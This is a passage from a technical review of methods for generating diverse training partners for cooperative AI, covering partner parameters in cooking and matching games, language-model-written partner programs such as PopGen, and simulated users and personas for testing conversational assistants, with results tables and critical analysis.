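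Eight conventions give 246 possible capability sets, so a few self-play agents can supply many different partners, although each self-play agent still needs a training run.

When partners differ, the learner has a reason to test them. Suppose that in the ten-round door game, matching at the left door now scores 0.6 and matching at the right scores 1. A stubborn partner always goes left. A flexible partner goes left until the learner tries the right door, then goes right from the next round on. A learner that always goes left scores 6 with either partner. A learner that goes left once and then tries the right scores 0.6 + 0 + 8 = 8.6 with the flexible partner, but only 5.4 with the stubborn one, because it has to return to the left. Testing therefore raises the learner's average score if more than about 19% of partners are flexible. A learner trained only with stubborn partners has no way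 to discover that testing can help.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this in a matching game with eight actions, a game in which agents meet at one of six landmarks, and a manufacturing game in which two agents pass an object back and forth and apply tools to it. The table shows scores as a percentage of the highest possible score, for versions of the games in which every convention has a different value.

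| Game | Test partners | Fictitious Co-Play | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching | Trained, adaptable | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Matching | Hand-written, adaptable | 14.9 | 17.2 |
| Landmarks | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Landmarks | Trained, adaptable | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Landmarks | Hand-written, adaptable | 27.9 | 36.6 |
| Manufacturing | Fixed | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| Manufacturing | Trained, adaptable | 14.5 | 53.7 |
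| Manufacturing | Hand-written, adaptable | 24.8 | 58.6 |

The trained test partners were made the same way as ConventionPlay's own training partners, so the hand-written partners are a fairer test. ConventionPlay still led with the hand-written partners, narrowly in the matching game and by a wide margin in the manufacturing game. Older learners did badly in the manufacturing game because each agent waited for the other to commit to a plan. In the matching game, CoMeDi's original learner scored 48.1 with the trained partners, much closer to ConventionPlay's score than Fictitious Co-Play's was.

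When its partner always followed the worst convention, the ConventionPlay learner tried better ones for three to six rounds before adopting the partner's. Most other learners adopted it within three rounds. A person might find the longer delay annoying, but Sriraman and colleagues did not test this with people.

### Choosing the parameters and their ranges

With a short list of parameters, a designer can request a particular kind of partner and see afterwards what the population covers, but someone has to know what belongs on the list. The 2023 researchers name this as a limitation of hidden-utility self-play, since a person must choose the events. Simmons and colleagues could draw on decades of measurements of human reactions, but no such measurements exist for most aspects of teamwork. In ConventionPlay, the designers chose the number of conventions from their knowledge of each game, although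 the program can also estimate it from the scores.

The scale of each parameter matters too. Ni and colleagues add random event rewards to the normal ones when they train partners for Overcooked. A soup takes three onions but only one plate, so they make the typical reward for picking up a plate about three times that for placing an onion. Otherwise, the random reward for onions would have far more influence than the one for plates.

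Even with a good list, independent random draws waste much of the effort. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* compares several ways of choosing ten settings of six event weights, one for each of its voting learners. These are the average scores in three kitchens, with test partners whose own reward weights were random:

| Way of choosing the ten settings | Random3 | Random0 Medium | Unident S |
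|---|---|---|---|
| The same default setting ten times | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Independent random draws | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Random draws spread evenly over each range | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Highest predicted score | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Chosen by a language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |

For the even spread, the researchers cut each weight's range into ten slices and used every slice once. This prevents the near-duplicates that independent draws produce, and it raised the score in all three kitchens. Choosing weights by predicted score worked about as well. Those weights covered only 63% of the range on average, compared with 97% for the even spread, but the partners' competence made up for the lost variety. Hidden-utility self-play scored only 15 to 27 in the same test, but it used one learner instead of a vote among ten, and a single Trajectory Diversity learner did no better.

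Another safeguard is to change only a few parameters at a time. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* limits each test partner to at most three preferences, so that every partner has a few recognisable habits instead of an arbitrary mixture.

A designer can also measure how much damage a setting does and use the worst ones less. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, the parameter is a situation that the partner must avoid, such as standing on a certain square. One network takes the blocked situation as an input and plays accordingly, so once it has trained, a new partner requires only a new draw. But some situations, such as picking up a plate, are essential to the task, and a cook that avoids them is useless. The program therefore estimates the loss ΔV that each blocked situation s causes in the expected score, and draws situations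 with probability proportional to

exp(−β · ΔV(s)).

The value of β rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first, all situations are equally likely. By the end, a situation with a 3-point loss comes up about a twelfth as often as one with a 0.5-point loss.

In Counter Circuit, learners from separate runs, when paired, scored 168 with this rule, 119 when every situation stayed equally likely, and 38 without blocked partners. The method also did best with human partners in a study of 40 participants. Blocking one situation at a time usually worked better than blocking several.

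The rule's drawback is that it treats a slow partner much like a failing one. For instance, blocking the onion supply could produce the tomato cook of the 2023 experiments. The more points the team lost because of that cook's preference, the less often the learner would practise with that cook.

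## Partners described in words and written as code by language models

Building partners from parameters requires a person who knows what can vary between them. *PopGen* uses a language model for this instead. The model generates ways of playing a game, describes them in words, and writes each one as a Python program that plays as the learner's partner. The goal is semantic diversity, meaning differences a person would mention when describing how somebody plays, rather than just different routes to the same job.

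### Choosing the descriptions

PopGen first gives Gemini 3 Flash a description of the game. The model proposes behaviours in batches of five and gives a probability for each, which encourages less obvious answers. Once it has produced twice as many behaviours as needed, PopGen prompts it again to merge the duplicates and keep the best.

To measure variety, the developers turn each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They scale every embedding e_k to length 1. The diversity of K descriptions is the average distance between pairs:

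D = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ_{k<l} √(2(1 − e_k · e_l)).

Suppose embeddings had two numbers, with "only loads onions" at (1, 0) and "only serves soup" at (0.6, 0.8). The dot product e_1 · e_2 is 0.6, so the distance between them is √0.8, or about 0.89. A rewording of the onion description might lie at (0.96, 0.28), about 0.28 from the original.

Nonsense would also score well on this measure, so a second model, Gemini 3 Pro, grades each description from 0 to 5 on relevance to the game, realism and specificity. The three grades add up to a quality score out of 15. The table compares three ways of asking for 30 behaviours.

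| Way of asking | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, in separate requests | 0.446 | 14.45 |
| In batches, with probabilities | 0.726 | 12.03 |
| In batches, with probabilities, then selecting (PopGen) | 0.728 | 12.74 |

Selection recovered some of the lost quality without reducing diversity. Selecting from four times as many behaviours as needed, instead of twice as many, slightly lowered diversity. The developers suspect that the model dropped unusual behaviours in favour of safe ones when it had more to choose from.

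### Turning a description into a program

PopGen then produces each partner in a loop:

1. Gemini 3 Flash writes a program from the description.
2. The program plays M episodes from different starting positions, with a fixed hand-written teammate.
3. A judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, examines the record and screenshots of each episode, decides whether the partner behaved as described, and gives its reasons.
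4. If enough episodes fit the description, PopGen accepts the program. Otherwise Gemini 3 Pro diagnoses the fault and the first model tries again.

The share of fitting episodes is the program's adherence to behaviour b:

Adh(π, b) = (1/M) · Σ_m J(τ_m, b),

where J is 1 if the judge accepts episode τ_m and 0 if it does not. A program that passes in 7 episodes out of 10 has an adherence of 0.7. If no attempt reaches the required level, PopGen keeps the best one.

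In Level-Based Foraging, the diagnosis led the model to correct a program that had swapped north and south, and to send the agent to a free square beside the food. Without the diagnosis, the model added a loading action that never checked whether the teammate was close enough to help.

Over five attempts, average adherence rose from 57% to 80% in the starting positions used for revision, but only from 57% to 66% in new ones. So in new positions, a finished partner doesn't follow its description about a third of the time. The true share could be higher or lower, because the same model writes and judges the programs, and may misread a description the same way both times.

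### Results with scripted partners

The developers trained learners for four games. In Rendezvous, two agents must meet at one of four landmarks. In Predator-Prey, agents can catch rabbits alone or more valuable stags together. The other two games were Level-Based Foraging and Overcooked with a large kitchen. Most training populations had four partners, but the Fictitious Co-Play population had 12, with three checkpoints from each of four seeds.

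The test partners were 16 hand-written scripts, four for each game, which the developers did not show to the language models. In Overcooked, one script only loads onions, one loads onions and starts the pot, one fetches a dish and serves, and one waits at the pot for the soup and serves it. Each cell below gives the average score with the four scripts, followed by the score with the lowest-scoring script in each run.

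| Training partners | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-Prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.70 / 1.41 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 1.59 / 1.33 | 120.9 / 31.2 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 / 1.40 | 0.59 / 0.49 | 1.02 / 0.64 | 86.3 / 11.2 |
| Maximum Entropy | 1.45 / 0.62 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 1.30 / 0.98 | 33.8 / 2.3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 1.27 / 1.07 | 40.5 / 0.0 |
| Self-play | 1.01 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 1.21 / 1.04 | 63.4 / 0.0 |

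PopGen's learner came first in every column and with 14 of the 16 scripts. Its lead is clearest in Predator-Prey. In Rendezvous, its worst-case score is nearly the same as CoMeDi's.

The Overcooked result is much less certain. PopGen's worst-case score averages 31.2 over five runs with a standard deviation of 44.6, so at least one run must have scored about 11 or less, no better than CoMeDi's average worst-case score. PopGen's higher average across the scripts also comes from only one of them, the cook that loads onions and starts the pot. With that partner, PopGen's learner scored 341 and CoMeDi's scored 81. Over the other three scripts, PopGen's learner averaged 47 and CoMeDi's averaged 88.

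PopGen's learner changed roles to suit its partner. With the cook that loaded and started the pot, it served about eight soups per episode. With either of the cooks that served soup, it loaded about five onions and served nothing. The self-play learner never loaded an onion with any of these partners.

Some of the older methods started from poor sets of agents, though. The 20 self-play agents behind the Overcooked comparison fetched onions and filled pots but served almost no soup, even with copies of themselves. The developers call this a collapse into a few conventions, but the agents may simply have needed more training. In Rendezvous, four self-play agents covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, which the developers also describe as collapse. Four random picks would cover 2.7 and twelve would cover 3.9, so the agents were about as varied as random picks, but there were too few of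 them.

The test may also favour PopGen, because its training partners and the test partners are all short scripts that follow rules somebody can put into words. The developers did not test their learners with people and acknowledge that a human study is still needed.

### More behaviours in the population

In another Overcooked experiment, the developers varied the number of distinct behaviours in the training pool from one to eight, adding copies where needed so that every pool had eight members. With one or two behaviours, every learner failed almost completely with at least one script. The worst-case score rose to as much as 39 with three or more. Adding the fourth behaviour raised the average score by 34%, and further behaviours added little.

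The diversity score also rose, from 0 with one behaviour to 0.51 with four, and then levelled off. The developers conclude that the first few behaviours cover most of the game. But much of the curve's shape may result from how the score is calculated. Eight copies of one partner score 0, which suggests that the score includes pairs of identical partners, whose distance is zero. In that case, a pool with four behaviours would reach 86% of the score of a pool with eight, even if all distinct behaviours were equally far apart.

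### Writing a reward function instead

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination*, had already used a language model to describe partners. In their method, SemDiv, the model translates each description into a reward function, and a partner learns by trial and error to maximise it. This resembles hidden-utility self-play, except that the rewards are written by a language model rather than defined by random weights. SemDiv keeps a partner only if its behaviour is meaningful, new and faithful to the description, and trains a policy for working with each partner it keeps. When the learner meets an unfamiliar partner, it chooses one of these policies by reasoning in language about which one fits.

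Li and colleagues tested SemDiv in four games, with five unfamiliar teammates in each. They report better coordination than with earlier methods, and partner behaviours that those methods never produced.

PopGen's developers compared programs and reward functions made from the same descriptions. They also tried having the language model choose every move itself during the game.

| How the description becomes a partner | Adherence in new starting positions | Time to make the partner | Time per episode |
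|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 66% | 8 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Reward function and training | 43% | 48 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Language model chooses each move | 49% | none | 110 seconds |

Learners trained with the programs scored higher with the scripted test partners in all four games. This comparison used only SemDiv's method of making partners, without its set of specialised policies.

A reward function can fail because different behaviours can often maximise it. Suppose the description is "leaves the serving to its teammate" and the reward is a point whenever the teammate serves. The partner may learn to do all the cooking, as the description implies, or to stand aside while a capable teammate does everything. A program states what the partner should do in each case. The gap in adherence between programs and trained partners was widest in Level-Based Foraging, at 61% to 13%. In Predator-Prey,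 where agents move continuously instead of choosing from a few discrete actions, the figures were 74% and 71%, and the language model choosing its own moves did best, at 93%.

### Do different descriptions call for different teamwork?

Two of PopGen's own test scripts are a counterexample to its assumption that partners with different descriptions need different responses from the learner. One partner "fetches a dish and serves" and the other "waits at the pot, then serves", but the learner behaved almost identically with both. It loaded 5.18 onions per episode with the first and 5.20 with the second, started the pot 4.85 times with each, and scored 53 with both.

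By contrast, two other scripts need different teammates although their descriptions differ by only a few words. One cook loads onions and starts the pot, while the other only loads onions and needs a teammate to start the pot. PopGen's learner scored 341 with the first cook and 36 with the second, and no other learner scored above 17 with the second. An embedding does not show which differences between descriptions change the teammate's job.

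A description can also leave out a detail that determines whether a learner succeeds with a partner. In the cat-and-dog signalling game, a learner that does perfectly with a player that turns the light on for a cat fails completely with one that turns it on for a dog, and vice versa. The description "uses the light to tell its teammate which animal it sees" fits both players.

The experiment on population size can't separate the effect of more partners from the effect of more diverse descriptions, because both increased together. A better test would compare populations of the same size that differ in how diverse their descriptions are. The developers had such sets of descriptions from comparing ways of asking for them, but they scored only the text and didn't train learners with partners made from it.

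*Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (2025) looks for variety in behaviour instead. Its method, PLAN-QD, searches for instructions that make language-model agents play a cooking game differently. The designer specifies which behaviours should vary, such as how a team divides its work, and the program finds the wording. The researchers found in a study of human teams that people differ in such ways too, and they generated agents with a similar range. Searching by behaviour avoids counting a reworded instruction as a new partner, but a person still has to decide which differences are worth having.

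### The habits of language models

A language model may also return to the same few ideas even when its wording varies. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports this in simulations of models interacting over 200 rounds. The researchers separately tried removing the models' memory of earlier rounds and steering them away from words they had already used. Both changes made the vocabulary more varied, but not the meaning. The study ran only three simulations per condition, with small and fairly old models.

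PopGen's developers found a milder version of the problem. When they asked a language model for new behaviours in one long conversation, the closest pair of descriptions was only 0.35 apart, compared with 0.47 for PopGen's method, although the wording was about equally varied. Switching to a more capable model improved the quality of the descriptions in both cases, but it increased their diversity only with PopGen's method and reduced it in the single conversation.

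Hayler and colleagues provide evidence about conventions. They asked five models to write programs for small cooperative games and told the models that their programs would play with independently written ones. Each program covered both roles. The programs generally did well when one program played both roles and much worse when two different programs were paired, even if the same model had written the two.

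Many of the programs relied on alphabetical order. They put "cat" before "dog" but differed in how they ordered the light's two states. Some put "on" first, although "off" comes first alphabetically, and used "on" for the cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they used "off" for the cat. Even a rule that everyone follows can fail when the words are translated, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

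Repeated requests to one language model sometimes produce incompatible conventions without any special training objective. This is a weakness in an agent that has to work with strangers, but it is useful for generating diverse training partners. Different models also tend to choose different conventions. In one game, players could match on the lever with the slightly higher payoff or on one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. A population written by either model alone would probably miss the other convention, and PopGen used only Gemini models.

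### Programs meant to suit anyone

Hayler and colleagues wanted to remove arbitrary conventions, so they wrote a coordination-friendly definition, a short set of instructions that developers could agree to give all their agents. Under the hand-written version, a policy is not coordination-friendly if it uses a signal that could be swapped for an equivalent one, or gives two interchangeable players roles they could just as well exchange. They also had a language model improve the instructions through repeated trials. The revised instructions tell agents to avoid actions that are "good only if a partner infers one specific unstated rationale".

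The hand-written definition worked well in the cat-and-dog game. When models chose each move themselves, it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's average score with its own copy from −0.75 to the guaranteed 5. In a ten-round version, though, Grok's score fell from 95.8 to 50, because the definition made players take the safe option every round even though they had time to establish a code and use it. Programs benefited less than models that chose each move, and mainly in the cat-and-dog game and the game with the red arrow.

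These instructions would be a poor way to generate training partners, because they steer every program towards the same cautious play. A learner that only met such partners would get no practice with one that insists on its own code. The researchers saw a similar effect with the improved definition. Programs were less varied when the original request included it than when the model wrote freely and a second model revised the result. PopGen likewise separates proposing behaviours from selecting them.

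### Realistic partners that can't do the task

None of PopGen's three quality grades measures competence. For example, no teammate can score with the cook that stands at the delivery point for the whole game. Its description, "Stands on the delivery square and never moves", is closely tied to the kitchen and leaves nothing vague, so it might get 4 for relevance and 5 for specificity. The grading instructions allow a 3 for realism if even 0.01% of players might play that way. The total of 12 would be close to PopGen's average of 12.74. The program would also follow its description perfectly.

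A search for harder partners would make this worse. The PopGen paper suggests writing new partners during training to target the learner's weaknesses. *LLM-TOC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) already does this. Its program finds moments when the learner's prospects changed unexpectedly, identifies the objects that most affected the estimate of those prospects, and describes the failure in words. A language model then writes a partner or opponent to exploit it. The method's stated goal is high regret, but in practice it keeps any program that runs and lowers the learner's score. The motionless cook meets both conditions, and "saboteur" is one of the five categories the paper uses to classify what the model writes.

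In four Melting Pot games, their learners reached 75% to 85% of the score of an agent trained directly on the test scenarios. Only one of these games was about cooking, and the others included contests modelled on rock-paper-scissors, where a hostile opponent is a fair test. The main comparison agents were trained by self-play or consulted a language model during play. The researchers also tested a version whose partners came from standard population-based training instead of written programs, but they did not compare against methods such as Fictitious Co-Play or CoMeDi.

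To check whether each program is competent, PopGen would have to train a best response to it. Testing the program with the fixed teammate from the writing loop isn't enough, since a low score might only mean that the two follow different conventions.

### Games without names for the roles

A kitchen suits this approach because its jobs have familiar names. Level-Based Foraging has less to name, and PopGen's average score there was only slightly higher than self-play's, at 0.87 versus 0.81. The game may offer fewer distinct ways to cooperate, which could explain both the small lead and why all the methods except CoMeDi scored fairly close together.

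*PopGen* also tested a method that asks the model to list the ways behaviours can differ before combining them. Its diversity was 0.532, compared with 0.728 for PopGen's own method. *PopGen* attributes the lower score to the difficulty of identifying meaningful differences in a game.

None of PopGen's four games depends on a code like those in Hanabi. Language models have learned some Hanabi conventions from what people have written about the game over the years. This didn't prevent failures in a small version of the game that Hayler and colleagues tested. One player often assumed that every card its teammate hinted at was safe to play, when the teammate hadn't meant that. In a new game with no such literature, a model would first have to work out which codes are possible. Methods such as ADVERSITY find codes by playing, without having to name them.

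## Simulated users for conversational agents

When someone asks a language-model assistant to change a flight booking, that person is the assistant's partner in the task, usually one it has not worked with before. A simulated user is a generated substitute for this person, normally a second language model instructed to play the customer. Unlike the short programs that language models write as partners for cooking games, a simulated user has to hold a conversation.

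A simulated user is competent, in a looser sense of the word, if it pursues one coherent goal and reacts plausibly to the assistant, even if it isn't skilful. For example, a customer who wants to exchange a pair of shoes might type four words at a time and give the order number only when asked. This customer is still competent, because a patient assistant can complete the exchange. A customer would be incompetent if they forgot which shoes they bought or invented an order.

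Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. The simulated customer receives a goal and some private facts. The assistant can look up and change records but must follow the company's policies, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

### Too helpful and too consistent

Developers train language models to be explicit and helpful, and the models keep these habits when they play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models playing the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. The models put most of their information in the first message and seldom sounded unsure. When the assistant made a mistake, people objected, while the models tried something else without objecting. On an index of similarity to human users that runs from 0 to 100, the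 best model scored 76.0, and separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers.

Simulated users can make an assistant look better than it is. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) reports that an assistant running on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users on τ-bench, but with 82.4% to 84.4% of users simulated by three frontier models. With users simulated by two small Qwen models, its success rate was only about 48%, so a difficult simulated user isn't necessarily a realistic one.

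Models can also be too good at the task to stand in for people. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber (2025) tested this on a stag hunt, where two hunters earn 5 points each for catching a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone for 1 point. They showed language models 15 positions on a small grid and asked which animal to pursue. Two expert judges and thirty people with little knowledge of game theory had already answered the same questions.

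Justus and Baber measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.60 and Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.58, while the human participants scored only 0.07. Justus and Baber take this as support for using the models as human proxies, but the gap suggests that the models may be poor proxies for training a learner that will mostly meet ordinary people. Telling a model to be risk-averse or risk-seeking shifted its choices and restored some of the variety among the participants, but someone has to know which instructions to give.

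### Matching frequencies or covering every kind

A designer who wants varied simulated users can either make each kind of person as common as in reality or include every kind. Suppose a food-delivery company tests its assistant with 24 simulated customers. The shares and success rates below are invented.

| Kind of customer | Share of real customers | Expected number, matching frequencies | Number, covering every kind equally | Assistant's success rate |
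|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, uses the app | 90% | 21.6 | 8 | 90% |
| In a hurry, skips questions | 9% | 2.2 | 8 | 60% |
| Has only a landline | 1% | 0.2 | 8 | 0% |

If the company draws its 24 customers at random from the real shares, there is a 79% chance that none of them has only a landline, in which case the company won't learn that the assistant fails such customers every time. The covering population always reveals the failure, but its average is misleading because the assistant succeeds with 50% of its customers and 86.4% of real ones. A designer who knows the real shares can correct the average by weighting the results, but weighting can't make up for a kind of customer missing from the sample.

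*DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) leans towards matching real people. Its system fills in each persona (a written description of an invented person) from a tree of about 8,500 human attributes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues evaluate the personas partly by comparing their answers to the World Values Survey with those of real citizens, and they narrowed the gap between the two by 31.7%.

### Evolving the program that writes the personas

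Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, a Google DeepMind project, aim for coverage. They search for a good program for writing personas, and anyone can then run it on a new context such as "clients of food delivery apps in London". Each candidate program goes through the following loop:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes questionnaires in advance. Each has a context, two or three axes along which people might differ, such as diet and budget, and questions with five-point answers.
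2. The candidate program produces 25 personas for a questionnaire. It has a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, sketch them one after another and decide where each falls on the axes, then expand all the sketches in parallel.
3. Gemma plays each persona and answers the questions. The program clears its memory after every question, so that one answer can't influence the next. The average answer on each axis gives the persona a position in the space of possible answers.
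4. Six measures score how well the 25 positions fill that space.
5. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves code by repeated rewriting, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a sample of the personas with their scores and has it edit the program.

The search ran for 500 iterations in ten separate groups of programs. Each group kept its best program on each measure, and the strongest groups periodically replaced the weakest.

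The measures are the share of the space that the personas cover, the volume of the smallest convex shape around them, the average distance between two personas, the smallest distance between two personas, the size of the largest empty region, and the difference from an evenly spread reference set. A poor population can score well on any one of them. Suppose four personas are placed on two axes that run from 1 to 5. If they sit at the corners, the shape around them has the maximum area of 16 and their average distance is 4.55, but no persona has moderate views, and the centre is 2.83 from the nearest persona. If they sit at (2, 2), (2, 4), (4, 2) and (4, 4), the area falls to 4 and the average distance to 2.28, but no point in the space is more than 1.41 from a persona.

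The search made similar changes across the best programs. These programs used a rule to space positions evenly on the axes, much like the evenly spread reward weights that worked well for cooking partners. They also tended to replace invented childhood memories with beliefs and everyday rules for making decisions, and to add examples of how the person behaves.

### What the evolved personas covered

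The best program covered 82% of the answer space on ten questionnaires that the search had never used. The best of four comparison methods covered 73%, and a model given only a name for each persona covered 44%.

Paglieri and colleagues then compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people's answers to the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test. They also ran two product trials, in which 25 personas reacted to a $140-a-week meal-delivery plan or to an AI assistant's plan for moving to London. A language model listed the problems the personas raised.

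| Source of the personas | Range of human personality answers covered | Meal-plan problems found | Relocation problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 62.9% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Same starting program, rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.1% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron, a set based on US demographics | 51.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Concordia, which invents formative memories | 44.0% | 61.7% | 68.9% |
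| Names only | 28.1% | 15.7% | 46.9% |

The evolved personas also came closest to the real frequencies of personality scores, although they weren't optimised for this. The other populations clustered around agreeable, stereotypical answers, so spreading the personas out brought the distribution closer to the human one. Almost all (98%) of the evolved personas stayed within the range of real answers, so the spread didn't come from bizarre characters. Their coverage was still well below the 91.1% reached by a fresh sample of people. The test was also not entirely new to the system, because the Big Five Inventory was one of four examples Gemini used to write the training questionnaires.

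In the product trials, the evolved personas raised problems such as a shared fridge with no room for a week of meals and a deposit due before the first salary payment. The percentages are shares of all the problems the five methods found between them. No real customers took part, so the trials can't show how many problems all five methods missed.

Without any evolution, Claude's single rewrite achieved about half of the evolved program's gain over Concordia in the personality test and four-fifths of it in the meal-plan trial, where the difference between the two programs was within the margin of error. The evolutionary search took about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma, though the finished program takes little compute to run.

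Personas that answer questionnaires differently may still behave alike. Paglieri and colleagues checked this with a scene in which a distracted driver has damaged the persona's car. Personas from the comparison methods stayed polite and conciliatory, while some of the evolved ones lost their temper. They also asked three language models to judge whether 1,000 evolved personas were plausible, and the judges accepted between 93.0% and 99.2% of them. Such ratings need careful interpretation, because in the meal-plan trial the personas with only a name were rated the most plausible and found the fewest problems.

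### The same errand with different customers

A simulated user needs a goal, unlike a persona that only answers a survey. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goal, private facts and success test of the τ-bench task and varies only how the customer communicates. It does this by adding a paragraph of instructions, called a persona policy, to the simulated user's prompt.

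Their program begins with four behaviours that can each be on or off: terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. For each errand, a language model proposes up to ten customers together, so that they differ, and then writes instructions for each. An evolutionary search rewrites the program, including the list of behaviours. The evolved instructions are much more concrete than the original labels. For instance, a customer might have to leave the order number out of the first message or answer only one of the assistant's questions at a time. The customers include a distracted commuter and a forgetful elderly person.

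To judge realism automatically, Chopra and colleagues reduce each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the user objects. A classifier trained on real and default simulated users then estimates the probability that a person produced them. This is the human-likeness score. The second half of the objective is coverage of real behaviour:

coverage = 1 − (d₁ + d₂) / 2D, or 0 if that is negative,

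where d₁ is the average distance from a real user to the nearest simulated one, d₂ is the average distance from a simulated user to the nearest real one, and D is the average distance between two real users.

If three real users write 5, 10 and 30 words per message, D is 16.7. Three simulated users who all write 10 words give d₁ = 8.3 and d₂ = 0, for a coverage of 0.75. If they instead write 5, 10 and 60 words, d₁ is 6.7 and d₂ is 10, and coverage drops to 0.5. Exaggerating the most talkative user therefore lowers coverage more than leaving that user out, which discourages caricatures. But d₁ averages over real users, so a rare kind of person has little effect on it. The objective falls somewhere between matching frequencies and the full coverage that Paglieri and colleagues want.

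The default simulated customers in the retail tasks averaged 54.6 words per message, the evolved ones 11.4 and real people 9.2. With one of the three models that Chopra and colleagues used to play the customer, evolution raised the human-likeness score from 0.11 to 0.78 and coverage from 0.05 to 0.60. Real people scored 0.95 and 0.61. The search still produced difficult customers, and scored about as well, when it began with only polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient behaviours, so the difficult customers did not come simply from the starting list.

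Sixteen human judges, who didn't know which users were simulated, read 87 retail conversations. They judged the user to be human 80.4% of the time for evolved simulated customers, 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for default simulated customers.

The classifier is easier to pass than this suggests. On ordinary chatbot conversations, the evolved users got a human-likeness score of 0.990, while real people got 0.989. But Chopra and colleagues also compared average behaviour directly, and on that measure the evolved users scored 49.7 out of 100 for similarity to people, against 81.4 for real users. The classifier had learned only to separate people from the default simulator, so a simulated user can pass by differing from the default in the right few ways.

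Rewriting recorded conversations is another way to keep the goal fixed. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built 743,010 personas with details such as typing habits and native language, and had language models rephrase existing users' messages in the personas' voices. In an automatic check, 96.6% of the rewrites kept the original intent and 67.1% took on the persona's style. A stricter check found that about three-quarters kept the request with nothing added or dropped. This produced about 1.24 million conversations for training assistants, but they don't provide a live user who can react to a new answer.

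### What training on simulated users does

Paglieri and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Justus and Baber tested with simulated people but did not train any agents on them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest training experiment in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, with the same reward and judges, and changed only the simulated user.

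The simplest simulated user was a language model told to play a person with a given aim. A second began with real people's opening messages, and a third received a persona instruction, such as to be impatient. The last was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one, first on WildBench, a benchmark made from real conversations, and then with people.

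| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-player with personas | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In the human study, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn. Training with the plain role-player had no detectable effect on their choices. Participants clearly preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, and they also chose it over the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

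Personas helped on WildBench, but the assistant trained with them won only 51.0% of comparisons against the one trained on real opening messages, which is about even. A short list of personality instructions seems to add little to what real opening messages already supply. Using a larger model to role-play the user also brought no significant gain, whereas a larger fine-tuned user model produced a better assistant.

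Suh and colleagues also found the gap between self-play and cross-play. The assistant trained with the role-player scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-player and 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7 with the role-player and 82.5 with the fine-tuned user, so training with the less cooperative partner did not lower its score with the role-player. The experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from that of realism, because fine-tuning on human messages provides both.

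It also fits poorly with the results of Zhou and colleagues. UserLM-8B, a simulator trained in much the same way, scored only 62.0 on their similarity index, below many ordinary models that had simply been told to play the customer. WildChat users set their own goals, and a model trained on their messages may be worse at sticking to an assigned task. A simulator that suits a writing assistant may therefore be a poor choice for an airline's customer service assistant.

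Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned one customer service assistant on successful conversations with default simulated customers and another on the same amount of data from a mixture that included evolved customers. They then tested the assistants with simulated customers from a separate project who were sceptical, incoherent, impatient or confused. Before fine-tuning, the assistant's success rate in the retail tasks was 65% with default customers and 18.1% with these difficult ones. Training on default conversations raised the success rate with difficult customers to 21.3%, and training on the mixture raised it to 25.0%. The assistant trained on the mixture had six more successes than the one trained on default conversations, out of 160 conversations across 40 retail tasks, and five of the six were with confused customers.

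They also had 36 people hold 239 live chats with the two assistants. Training on the mixture raised task success from 29.5% to 36.4% and cut the share of chats with actions the customer didn't want from 18.6% to 10.2%. Chopra and colleagues call the first change a 23% improvement, but it is seven percentage points, only about one standard error if the chats are treated as independent. The fall in unwanted actions is nearly two standard errors. The participants were also playing assigned customers, and on-screen cards suggested what their character might want or feel next.

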